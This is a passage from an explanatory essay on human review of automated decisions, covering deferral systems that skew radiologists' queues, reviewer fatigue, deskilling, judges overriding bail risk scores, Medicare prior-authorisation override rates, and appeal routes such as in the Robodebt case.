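Pesenti and colleagues found that deferral systems pass on a disproportionate share of the kinds of cases that were rare in their training data. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three common methods deferred roughly 10% of X-rays, they passed on 38%, 46% and 48% of the ones with a collapsed lung. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 patients had the condition, the 100 X-rays deferred to a radiologist would include between 11 and 15 of theirs, making the condition about four times as common in her queue as among all 1,000 patients.

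In an experiment on how a lopsided queue affects people, 226 volunteers sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth". Some saw an even mix, while others saw 90% smooth galaxies or 90% not smooth. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, but only 62% when 90% of the pictures were smooth. They also did worse on the galaxies that were not smooth when those made up 90% of the pictures.

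This is the opposite of a better-known problem, in which airport screeners and radiologists miss things because they are rare. The researchers think the volunteers expected a mixture, so after a long run of "smooth" answers they began to doubt themselves and switched to the wrong one. The analysis supporting this was exploratory. Experienced radiologists may have more realistic expectations than volunteers looking at galaxies, or they may start to miss rare cases in the usual way. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that their cases may not be evenly mixed, which would be easy to try.

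Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, which found that their specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from 17 to 28 for every 100 healthy women. A deferral system that ignores the time of day will send radiologists too many cases when they are tired and too few when they are fresh.

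Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that takes into account the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose performance declined over each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. They measured how often the system and radiologist together ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. This rose from 79.2% with ordinary deferral to 83.6% with the new system, and from 77.4% to 80.6% when they copied the pattern of an emergency department. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

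They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be chance. In the simulated version of this test, hiding the person's recent results from the system reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because how far the person was through the session was nearly enough information on its own. If that carries over to hospitals, a sensible rota might achieve much of the benefit without any new software.

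A system that takes work away from people when it judges them to be tired is somewhat troubling, because it leaves less human oversight if the software is also wrong. Mou and colleagues raise this concern, warn that managers could use the records to monitor staff, and want experts to be able to override the system. A system that stops deferring to someone also stops collecting evidence about her performance, so it may not detect that she has recovered after a break.

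Loss of practice is slower and harder to see. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes, such as in the mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop. The study also looked at doctors who had AI assistance, rather than doctors who received only deferred cases. But a radiologist who never sees a normal X-ray could plausibly lose her sense of what normal looks like.

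One precaution is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the software would have decided alone. In the agency above, 2% of the remaining 1,800 cases would be 36 a day, or about 3.6 hours of extra work. The reviewers would stay in practice, their queue would be less lopsided, and the agency would discover some of the errors in cases that the software had rated as high-confidence. The agency would have to hide which cases were extra, or reviewers might rush them.

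### Whether they can overturn the machine

Human reviewers don't always follow an algorithm. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return or must put up cash bail. A formula scored each person's risk of missing court or committing another crime, and the judge saw the score only in randomly selected cases. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

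That average may hide opposing effects. There was weak evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the formula rated as risky. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the scores did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the formula alone would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide. So in this court, it was useful that judges could ignore the scores. But a contractor's employee with a few minutes per case may find it harder to disagree than a judge, who is used to exercising authority and giving reasons.

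How often reviewers overturn the machine is easy to count but hard to interpret. According to AASM, the American sleep medicine academy, a lawsuit over the Medicare pilot cites newspaper figures for Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that the system had not. This suggests that the AI's first answer was often too strict, or that doctors often left out a document. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that clinicians with heavy workloads will simply accept the AI's view. The Texas figures give little support to that concern, but they don't show how carefully clinicians reviewed the refusals they confirmed.

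A low rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose reviewers overturn 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If only 20 were wrong, the reviewers may have caught every error, but if 200 were wrong, they caught at most one in ten. An organisation can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by slipping in recommendations it knows are wrong, as the Houston laboratory does with mock forensic cases, and making sure nobody acts on them. If reviewers pass most of the planted errors, the review is a formality, however much authority the rules give them.

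The people affected also need a way to overturn the machine's decisions. When a Medicare patient's doctor gets a refusal, the patient can ask the doctor to resubmit the request as often as they like, and the doctor can ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians, but both routes lead back to the company that refused. According to the rules summarised in the Congressional Record, copied at congress.wiki (2026), a formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare's regional contractor has denied the claim. Somebody therefore has to provide the treatment without knowing who will pay for it. Magnuson offered to pay for his injection himself, at a possible cost of $600. He has since had it, and when he spoke to the BBC's magazine, he was still waiting to hear whether he would have to pay.

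Many people will give up sooner, or never ask. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, visits for steroid injections fell by 15.0% compared with other states, and visits for the other listed treatments fell by 19.5%. One of the researchers, Hannah Neprash, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Counting successful appeals wouldn't answer that either, because it leaves out patients who gave up.

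It is also hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Hanson reports that CMS complained to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters. EU law gives people some protection against this. After an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain intelligibly how it used her data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

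Robodebt's victims could appeal, and some won. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the department went on using it for other people, as Community Legal Centres Australia describes. The department didn't challenge those rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore. One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.
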